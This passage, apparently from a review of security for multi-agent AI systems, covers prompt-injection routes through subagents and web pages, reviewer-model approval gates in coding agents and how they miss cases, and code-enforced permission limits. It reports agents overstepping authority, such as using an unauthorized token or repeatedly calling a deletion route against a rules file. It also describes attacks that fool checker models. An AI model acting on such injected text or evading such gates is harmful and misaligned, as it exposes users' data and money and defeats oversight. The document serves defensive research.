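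Some labels stated whether a subagent belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Orchestrators obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9 percent of tasks when these labels were true and in 74.6 percent when they were reversed. The effect on actions was smaller. The harmful response determined the action taken in 18.1 percent of tasks with true labels and 25.3 percent with reversed ones.

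The labels may not explain the whole difference, because in the paper's worked examples the set of models behind the labels changed along with the labels. Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for each combination of seven label settings, three harmful goals and three rules for how many subagents to consult, so each combination could not have been repeated with every set of models.

Orchestrators acted on a harmful response in 72.0 percent of cases even when another subagent contradicted it, averaged over the 16 combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6 percent of such cases under the OpenCode harness. When orchestrators could consult as few subagents as they liked, however, 73.2 percent of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

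Acting on the harmful subagent's response also didn't always cause harm. Kimi K3 acted on it in 92.0 percent of the contradicted cases, yet had the lowest harm score of all 16 combinations. The 72 percent therefore measures whose advice prevailed, not how often harm resulted.

Proving that the labels were genuine didn't help. With Minimax M3 as orchestrator, the proof raised the harm score in all three harnesses, though in one only from 16.7 to 16.9. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the labels more persuasive. A verified label shows which model gave the advice, but that model may still have read a poisoned page.

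### Readers, actors and the path between them

Untrusted text enters a system through agents that read text an outsider can write, and there are usually more of these agents than the design suggests. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, from the security company Trail of Bits, presents demonstrations built with Google's Agent Development Kit. It gives no success rates, so the demonstrations establish only that such hijacking is possible.

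In one demonstration, a model screens the web pages that an agent reads, but the attack is in the web address, which the user pastes in and the screening model never sees. In another, a hostile page gets an agent to save a false user preference. The preference has no effect until the agent opens a second page containing the attack's code, when it makes the agent pass the code to another agent that runs it. Someone who looked for the cause only in the second page would miss the saved preference. In a third, the code-running agent creates a web page that the web agent then reads, so the system's own output becomes hostile input to it.

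What an attacker can do depends on which agents the text can reach. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, points out that the authority reachable through an agent matters as well as the agent itself. At Dana's shop, a subagent that reads delivery notes might have no tools, but if it reports to an orchestrator that can issue refunds, text in a delivery note could still lead to a refund. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send things out can also occur in a team where no single agent has all three. In Trail of Bits' example, the web agent reads both the hostile pages and a set of medical records, and the code-running agent sends the records out.

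The remaining factor is the form in which text passes from reader to actor. A system is most exposed when a reader's free text becomes part of an instruction to an agent that can act, with no mark of where the text came from. If the shop instead allowed its reading subagent to return only a date and one of three order statuses, a sentence in a delivery note couldn't reach the orchestrator and introduce a request for an email or a refund.

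That restriction still leaves the attacker some influence. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that untrusted data can still select among steps that the plan already contains, which they call branch steering. For example, if one of the three statuses is "lost in transit" and the shop's plan refunds lost orders, an attacker can get a refund by writing a delivery note that tricks the subagent into returning that status. Preventing this requires a gate that compares the status with the carrier's record.

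## Approval by people and by reviewer models

When an action needs approval, either a person or a reviewer model can make the final decision. Coding agents have moved furthest towards using reviewer models. OpenAI released Auto-review, a reviewer model for Codex, in April 2026. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on what their reviewers approve and miss.

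### Auto-review in Codex

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer takes the user's place when Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox, and the sandbox's limits stay the same. A review starts when a shell command needs to run outside the sandbox, when the sandbox blocks a network connection, or when the agent asks to edit a file outside its permitted folders. Visits to new websites and calls to connected tools that require approval also trigger a review. Requests to control a desktop application still go to the user.

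The reviewer is a second Codex agent. It receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, but rarely does. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI separated the two roles because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

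After a denial, the main agent receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by other means. It can continue with a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The turn ends after three denials in a row, or after ten within its last 50 reviews.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve the action from a list of recent denials. This approval covers only that exact action and allows one retry, which goes through Auto-review again. The reviewer's input includes the user's approval, but the reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. The user's approval is therefore evidence for the reviewer, whose second verdict is binding. If the reviewer refuses again, the user can run the command by hand.

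### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions | Whose output settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 | The main agent's tool call |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 | The reviewer's approval |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer alternative | 4 | The reviewer's denial |
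| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 | The reviewer's denial |

The last two rows concern the original requests, which never ran. If one of the four safer alternatives stayed inside the sandbox, the agent's tool call was enough to run it. If it crossed the sandbox boundary, the reviewer also had to approve it. In the other three cases, the user's refusal would end the request, while approval would send it back to the reviewer.

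Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. This 240-fold difference is close to OpenAI's figure of roughly 200 for Auto-review in general. But nearly 93 percent of the actions had no reviewer, so their safety depended on the main agent and on how restrictive the sandbox was.

The 99 percent approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100. OpenAI measured detection separately, mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3 percent of prompt-injection cases that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The denial rate for prompt injection falls to 90.2 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most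 of these additional cases because they weren't serious enough. In a third test, it would have rejected at least one action in 96.1 percent of the runs it was supposed to catch.

If the 90.3 percent also held for real requests and all seven denials were correct, about 7.8 of the 720 requests would have been dangerous. The reviewer would have approved about 0.8 of those, or one in every 13,000 actions. This estimate is rough because synthetic cases may be easier or harder than real ones, and it leaves out any harm done inside the sandbox.

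OpenAI warns that Auto-review is no defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could act within the sandbox or submit a request that looks harmless, so OpenAI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have both found in tests that attacks can mislead their reviewer models. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses Auto-review internally alongside network rules and administrator settings that its employees can't override.

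### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode sorts actions by kind and doesn't require a sandbox. The user's own rules come first, and Anthropic notes that a rule to refuse an action or ask the user takes effect before the action reaches the reviewer model. Claude Code then allows reads and most edits inside the project folder without review. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and creating subagents, goes to the reviewer model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The binding output for a project edit is therefore the agent's own tool call. For a shell command it is usually the classifier's approval, and where a rule requires asking the user, it is the user's answer.

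Some users had set broad permission rules to avoid approval prompts, such as one allowing any Python command. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let some of the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier receives less than the Codex reviewer does. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple look-ups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that leaving these out prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up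 that ID or made it up.

A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. A second stage, which reasons before it answers, reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
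| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through, to 17 percent. That is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. These figures also come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change. The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

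Users can state restrictions in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that a condition for lifting it has been met. Anthropic warns that the classifier rereads these restrictions from the conversation each time, so a restriction is lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it.

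When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also pick a blocked action from a list and approve it by hand, and that approval overrides the block. In Codex, by contrast, the retry returns to the reviewer. The user can't use the list to approve what Anthropic calls hard denies, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. When no user is available, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with its other work.

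### Subagents under auto mode

The classifier checks a subagent at three points. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads the handoff and can refuse it. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same review as the main agent's, and the classifier can block any that reach it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reads the full history of its actions. If something looks wrong, Claude Code adds a security warning to the subagent's report but still delivers the report to the orchestrator.

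The verdict is therefore a veto at the first two points and a warning at the third. Vetoing the finished report would be too late to stop the subagent's actions, but it could keep hostile text in the report from reaching the orchestrator. The orchestrator must instead act on the warning.

Anthropic added the first check because the classifier treats the orchestrator's handoff as the user's message when it reviews a subagent. Anything in the handoff would otherwise look as if the user had authorized it. The vendor payments in MasDrift suggest that a handoff can still look harmless at this check when it leaves out the user's words about approval. When the subagent then tries to pay, the classifier may have no record of the restriction. It might still block the payment, because it is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. Anthropic's error rates don't separate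 subagents from main agents, so they don't show how often this works.

### People compared with the classifier

Much of the case for reviewer models is that people are poor at this job. For a comparison that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed give the full breakdown:

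| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed and caught dangerous commands at the same rate, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many prompts, explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate is very low, so showing these testers fewer prompts wouldn't have made them good reviewers.

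The setting was artificial in ways that probably made people look worse. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and knew less about what a command might damage. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. The commands were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with a list of dangerous things to block. The classifier's known weakness is judging what the user agreed to, which a real user would know better. The comparison leaves out harmless commands, so it can't show whether people or the classifier would have refused more of those. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant prompting doesn't make people safe. He also points to the 11 percent that the classifier missed and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

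Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most prompts are for harmless actions, and OpenAI's reviewer model approves an even larger share. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so the riskier work may have ended up in manual mode.

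Developers' own accounts suggest that many approvals get little attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was similar among careful code reviewers (61 percent) and the others (67 percent). It was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43 percent among those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and the habits were self-reported.

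### Refusing an action or asking a person

A reviewer model that suspects a problem can deny the action or ask a person to decide. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. It proposed 11 necessary actions and seven that went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

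One group of participants decided on every action and blocked 59.6 percent of the seven that should have been blocked. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and could either allow them or escalate them to the participant. The model escalated all seven, but participants approved 142 of the 308 resulting requests and so blocked only 53.9 percent. If the model had been able to deny actions itself, it would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three that the task required.

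Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes. In the first group, 88 percent of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the two groups blocked about 68 and 60 percent, far above the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but Yan's participants saw a plain description of each action, with the recipient, amount or data involved, made at most 18 decisions, and had no real money or data at stake.

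A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an approval screen can make people feel in control without stopping many overreaching actions.

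However much a reviewer model improves, the user has the advantage of knowing what they meant by "clean up the PR" and may also know that a server with "test" in its name holds real customer data. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

But without a reviewer model, requests often get no careful human review. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one employee had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex in a mode named "yolo". A classifier that misses 17 percent of overeager actions is a large improvement over no review, though it may be worse than a person who reads and understands each request. The sensible arrangement is to let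 a model handle the many routine requests and have a person decide the few whose consequences are serious and whose purpose only that person knows. Yan's results suggest that the person will need a clear description of each request and a real reason to refuse some of them.

### What other tests found

A system may perform well even when its reviewer contributes little. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09 percent without any permission checks, so the classifier could lower it very little. Auto-review made a much clearer difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. The test used versions from July 2026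 and excluded both companies' own browser safeguards.

A reviewer model also can't block actions that aren't sent to it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 infrastructure tasks that deliberately left the target, reach or risk of an action unclear. Of the 253 actions in which the agents changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which weren't sent to the classifier, so the agent's tool call took effect without review. Agents often made such edits when the command-line tool they expected wasn't available. Across all 253 actions, the system missed 81.0 percent of those that exceeded the user's authorization. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted ones.

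These rates describe an early version and tasks chosen to be difficult, so they don't predict how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. They are consistent with Anthropic's finding that the classifier has trouble judging how far the user's permission extends. A better classifier wouldn't solve the separate problem of unreviewed edits. Anthropic allows these edits because users can inspect and reverse them through version control, but that doesn't help if the edited file controls a live system.

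A reviewer model's accuracy also depends on how its policy is worded. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 fast models that return probabilities instead of text, along with two general models, on whether synthetic tool calls violated rules such as "permanently deletes data". With one-sentence rules, one of the best models, Jev 1.14, detected 89.3 percent of violations but also flagged 30.6 percent of harmless actions, because each action had to pass 23 rules and a false alarm on any of them was enough to flag it. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised detection to 98.2 percent and reduced false alarms to 4.8 percent. All 23 models that Beno could compare this way detected more violations with the longer rules.

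Beno's company sells an approval system, and models wrote and labelled the test cases. The labels followed the same detailed boundaries as the longer rules, so part of the improvement came from how the test was labelled. In the main test, the models also didn't see what the user had asked for. They could recognise that a command deletes data, but they weren't tested on whether the user wanted the data deleted, which is where Anthropic's classifier makes most of its mistakes.

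### Approval based on consequences

A command's text often doesn't reveal what it will do, which is a problem for both people and reviewer models. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four kinds of action without careful checking, including destructive commands. The survey can't establish why, but people may review better when they have something concrete to check.

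Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding on it. Suppose a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent requests `make clean && make`. What this deletes depends on a separate file in the project. Caper proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the sandbox, which has no network access.
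2. It runs the command there, records what happens and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It gives a reviewer model the task, the conversation, the command and a short report of the effects, such as "source files deleted".
4. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changed files and releases the output. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The reviewer's verdict is still binding, but it now comes after the command has run and before its effects become permanent. The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks with various dangers and on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of the 102 had a matching task with the same command but a harmless tool, so refusing the matching task was always a mistake.

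| Approval system | Harm, varied dangers | Harm, hidden in a tool | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows make the fairest comparison because they use the same harness, agent and reviewer model. The reviewer was GPT-5.6 Luna, not the model Anthropic uses, so the figures for auto mode are better evidence about its design than about the product.

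A stricter reviewer wouldn't have solved this problem. Without the report of effects, Caper's own reviewer model let harm through in 17.6 percent of the hidden-tool tasks, but it also blocked 61.8 percent of their harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects from the command and its files, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but false blocks stayed at 61.8 percent. When the reviewer received the observed effects instead, harm was 7.8 percent and false blocks fell to 1.0 percent, or one twin in 102. The extra evidence raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

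The timing of the verdict also matters. A rival system, YoloFS, showed the agent what each command had changed and left it to undo any damage. Harm still occurred in 35.3 percent of the hidden-tool tasks, mostly where the agent never reversed anything.

Caper covers only shell commands. It also observes only a single run, so a program that behaves differently later could evade it. More importantly, restoring a snapshot can't undo anything that has left the sandbox, so the method is well suited to deleted files but much less useful for payments and messages. With the network off, a trial run of the email to Dana would show only that a program had tried to reach the mail server.

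## Limits on authority enforced in code

A human or model reviewer judges each request as it arrives, but designers can also set limits in advance on what an agent may do. Many write these limits in a prompt or in a rules file that the agent reads before it starts, and rely on the agent to follow them. Others use ordinary software to block requests that exceed them.

### A rules file and a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a one-page rules file. Three of them (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) were also tested on boundaries around a mock web service, with their permission prompts switched off. A gate containing no model checked each request against a fixed list, and blocked and logged any that were forbidden. In one set of tasks, the approved route rejected the request, and the documentation mentioned an old route marked "do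 not use". In another, the agent's access token didn't work, a more powerful token was stored in a file, and the documentation described a route that deletes data. In the third, planted text contained an instruction for the agent to send its token to a new address.

Agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. With no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused them in three of those. In one run with the rules file, OpenCode sent seven requests to the deletion route, then cited in its final message the rule that such requests need a second person's confirmation.

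The rules file may still have had some effect. OpenCode used the powerful token in all five runs without the file and in one of five with it, when the gate blocked it. Five runs are too few to be sure. A mistake in Dhuri's script also left the gate on at these three boundaries in every run, with or without the file, so the test can't show how often the file alone would have prevented a crossing.

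Agents can read the same sentence differently. One rule in the file told four agents to make certain operations safe to repeat by requiring a special key, and another told them to do exactly what the task asked. Codex required a key even for operations where the task hadn't mentioned one, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex's reading was defensible, which is a problem for anyone relying on the file as a control.

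Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance, so the gate's task was easier than that of most real gates. A user who says "don't pay anyone until I've approved the batch" hasn't supplied such a list.

### Checking each call against the user's request

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of turning such sentences into enforceable rules in MasDrift, their benchmark of ordinary office tasks with reserved actions. Both begin with a separate model that reads only the user's request and the tools' names and descriptions. It writes one rule for each tool, with a scope (the objects, content and recipients that a call may involve) and a stage (when the call may run). For the vendor payments, the policy permitted drafting the batch immediately but issuing payments only after the user's approval. It prohibited searching the company's policy manual as outside the task.

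When an agent requests a tool call, the system compares the call's arguments with the scope, using another model where the answer isn't obvious. Code then takes the stricter of two levels:

```
verdict = max(scope level, stage level)

level   scope              stage             verdict
0       call fits          current request   allow
1       unclear            after approval    ask the user
2       call goes beyond   never             deny
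```

A payment from the prepared batch scores 0 for scope and 1 for stage, so the system asks the user. A payment to a vendor outside the batch scores 2 for scope, and the system denies it.

The two defences differ in which policy they apply. Source keeps the original policy, P₀, outside the team of agents and checks every call against it. Chain passes a policy down with each handoff, and each new policy must be at least as narrow as the last:

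```
P′ ⊑ P  if, for every tool,
        every call within the scope of P′ is within the scope of P
        AND the stage in P′ is at least as strict as in P
```

At each handoff in Chain, a model reads the inherited policy, the subtask, and the next agent's role and tools, but not the user's original request. It then proposes restrictions, and code discards anything that would widen the policy. For example, if the first handoff is about checking purchase orders and the model sets the drafting tool to "never", no later handoff can restore the permission, even if an agent further down has to draft the batch.

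The table averages results over the eight multi-agent arrangements, both peer and hierarchical. The first three columns show the share of tasks with an unauthorized action, and the last two show the share of attempted calls that the task required but the defence blocked.

| Models | No defence | Source | Chain | Required calls blocked, Source | Required calls blocked, Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
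| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Sol leads, Nano elsewhere | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 51.7% |

Chain resulted in fewer unauthorized actions than Source, but it also disrupted legitimate work, lowering the share of completed tasks by 5 to 36 percentage points. Source lowered it by 1.6 points on average and 4.5 at most. Source also used fewer additional tokens (7 to 19 percent, against 16 to 42 percent for Chain).

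Most of the unauthorized actions in the Source column are ones that the system had stopped to ask about. The benchmark had no live user, so its software automatically approved every request for confirmation. When Xu and colleagues replayed the runs with every confirmation refused, the rate of unauthorized actions fell to 0.1 percent or less for every team. Refusing everything lowered completion by another 5.8 points for the all-Sol teams and by at most 1.1 for the others. The loss might be smaller in practice, because the replay gave agents no chance to find another way after a refusal. A real user would fall somewhere between approving everything and refusing everything, and the studies of human approval suggest that many would be closer to approving everything.

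The gate may not account for all of the improvement, because agents in the defended runs also had text about the policy added to their prompts. Under Source, the share of all-Sol runs in which an acting agent lacked the user's restriction fell from 44.7 to 1.1 percent. That drop would be surprising if a check on tool calls had been the only change.

A policy organised by tool can also miss information that a permitted call discloses. In one MasDrift run without a defence, three agents used the same tool to notify an outside office about a privacy audit. Two wrote the findings into the message, and the third passed only the identifier of a draft containing them. All three disclosed the same information, but a check on the third call's arguments would have found only the identifier. MasDrift has no attackers, so its results don't measure resistance to prompt injection.

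### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, the design that separates a planning model from a second model that reads untrusted data, in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the planning model writes its program in a restricted form of Python and that an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it and calls the tools. For Dana's email, the program might be:

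```
record = look_up_order("Dana Reyes")
date   = extract("delivery date", record)     # second model
send_email(to=record.email,
           body=f"Your order will arrive on {date}.")
```

A malicious delivery note can make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't add a refund to the program, because the planning model finished the program before any untrusted text arrived. If the interpreter has no further rules to apply, the program is the output that takes effect.

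Fixing the steps in advance doesn't protect the values that pass through them. If the program took Dana's address from the free text of the delivery note, an attacker could write in another address and receive the email. CaMeL therefore keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call. The shop's policy could block email to any address that came from a delivery note.

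For teams of agents, the most recent results come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who ran their multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark on five models. Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Every attack that still worked did so through boundary laundering. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two separate fields:

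```
slack_agent(
    message   = "Send the provided content to the recipient.",
    variables = {"recipient": "Dora", "content": feedback})
```

The receiving agent's planning model reads only `message`, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. For a single model, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent.

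On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before the tools returned their results. In several runs, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the orchestrator's program continued with the wrong data.

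GPT-5.5 resisted all of the AgentDojo attacks without CaMeL, so a developer who added CaMeL would give up some usefulness for protection that this test couldn't detect. The protection might still be worthwhile against attackers who adapt to the model.

The tests also ran without any of CaMeL's data policies, so they measured whether attackers could change the plan, not whether they could redirect data within it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the tracking. If a program sets a variable to "express" or "standard" depending on an untrusted note's contents, the interpreter may still label the variable as trusted.

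CaMeL is least useful when the user wants the agent to work out what to do from the material it finds. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) cites an evaluation in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. If the request is "deal with whatever this email asks for", the planning model has almost nothing to plan from unless it is allowed to read the email.

Nikolaou and colleagues' successor, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. Suppose a company requires approval from its incident team before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would discover that the approval was missing only when the program reached the disconnection, possibly after a long analysis. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model for repair.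 One of its rules reads:

```
AG( call_send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )
```

AG means "at every point on every path", so the program may never send money if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. The method assumes a loop could run any number of times, so it will sometimes reject a safe program. It leaves facts known only during the run, such as the actual recipient, to CaMeL's ordinary checks.

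### Permitted routes between agents

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) examines defences in which a model checks whether each call to an agent is related to the user's objective and likely to further it. Jha and colleagues built attacks that get past such checks even when an advanced model does the checking.

The attack by Triedman and colleagues shows why this is hard. According to its fake error message, running the file was the only way to read it, so running the file appeared to further the user's objective. Jha and colleagues argue that safety and functionality fundamentally conflict in these systems. An orchestrator is useful because it finds another way when the first attempt fails, and the attack depends on this behavior. Jha and colleagues also argue that definitions of "alignment" with the objective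 are brittle and that the checker has only partial information about what is happening.

Their own defence, ControlValve, generates a graph of which agents may call which others and blocks any run that departs from it. It also generates rules for when each call is allowed. For a request to display a file, the graph could connect the orchestrator to the reading agent and omit the code-running agent. Even if the orchestrator then treated the fake error as real, it would have no permitted way to run the file.

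If the user asks the system to read a script and fix it, however, the graph probably has to include the code-running agent. The attack can then follow a legitimate route, and only the rules for that particular call can stop it. When drawing up the graph, the designer still has to choose between a narrow one that blocks some useful recoveries from errors and a broad one that permits some attacks.

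### Delegated permissions that only narrow

A graph controls which agents can take part. Muruaga limits what each agent may do once it has a task. Standards such as OAuth, which lets one program act for a user at another service, can already record a chain of delegation. Muruaga objects that these standards don't calculate a narrower permission at each step or take account of what the agent has already done.

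In Muruaga's design, an agent's scope has four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D) and forbidden combinations of actions (X). At each handoff, software combines the sender's scope with the scope for the receiver's role:

```
S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂,  A₁ ∩ A₂,  D₁ ∩ D₂,  X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

Suppose the shop's orchestrator may read orders, send email and issue refunds, and the order clerk role permits reading orders and editing notes. An order clerk working for that orchestrator may only read orders, because that is the only permission the two share. These permissions are passed along in a signed record that agents can't alter, together with running limits such as the number of irreversible actions. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do never increases from one handoff to the next.

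This resembles MasDrift's Chain, which performed badly. But in Chain, a model guessed which permissions each subtask would need, while Muruaga's software intersects permissions written in advance for each role. That should avoid overly narrow guesses, as long as the roles suit the work. The comparison is untested, because Muruaga checked longer chains with 99 scripted scenarios and measured usefulness only on AgentDojo's single-agent tasks.

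Some rules forbid combinations of actions that are harmless separately. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send outside email, but not to do both in one session. Muruaga tested these rules on InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, assuming that the model always tries to carry out the attack.

| Type of attack | Cases | No limits | Complete set of combinations | One combination missing |
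|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 544 | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm | 510 | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

Leaving one pair of actions out of the set let almost 40 percent of the data thefts through. Even the complete set did not prevent most of the direct harm, because a single permitted action could cause it.

For AgentDojo, Muruaga simulated an attacker taking over the model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without limits and never succeeded with them. The limits cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 percent and that of record manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. These reductions came mostly from checking whether an action belonged to the declared task. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 12 created a calendar entry during a task that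 already involved writing something.

In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the limits lowered the share of completed tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions and by 13.9 when the system refused them. Muruaga wrote the policies for these benchmarks and corrected faulty ones before the final runs, so a company writing rules for attacks it hasn't seen would probably leave more gaps.

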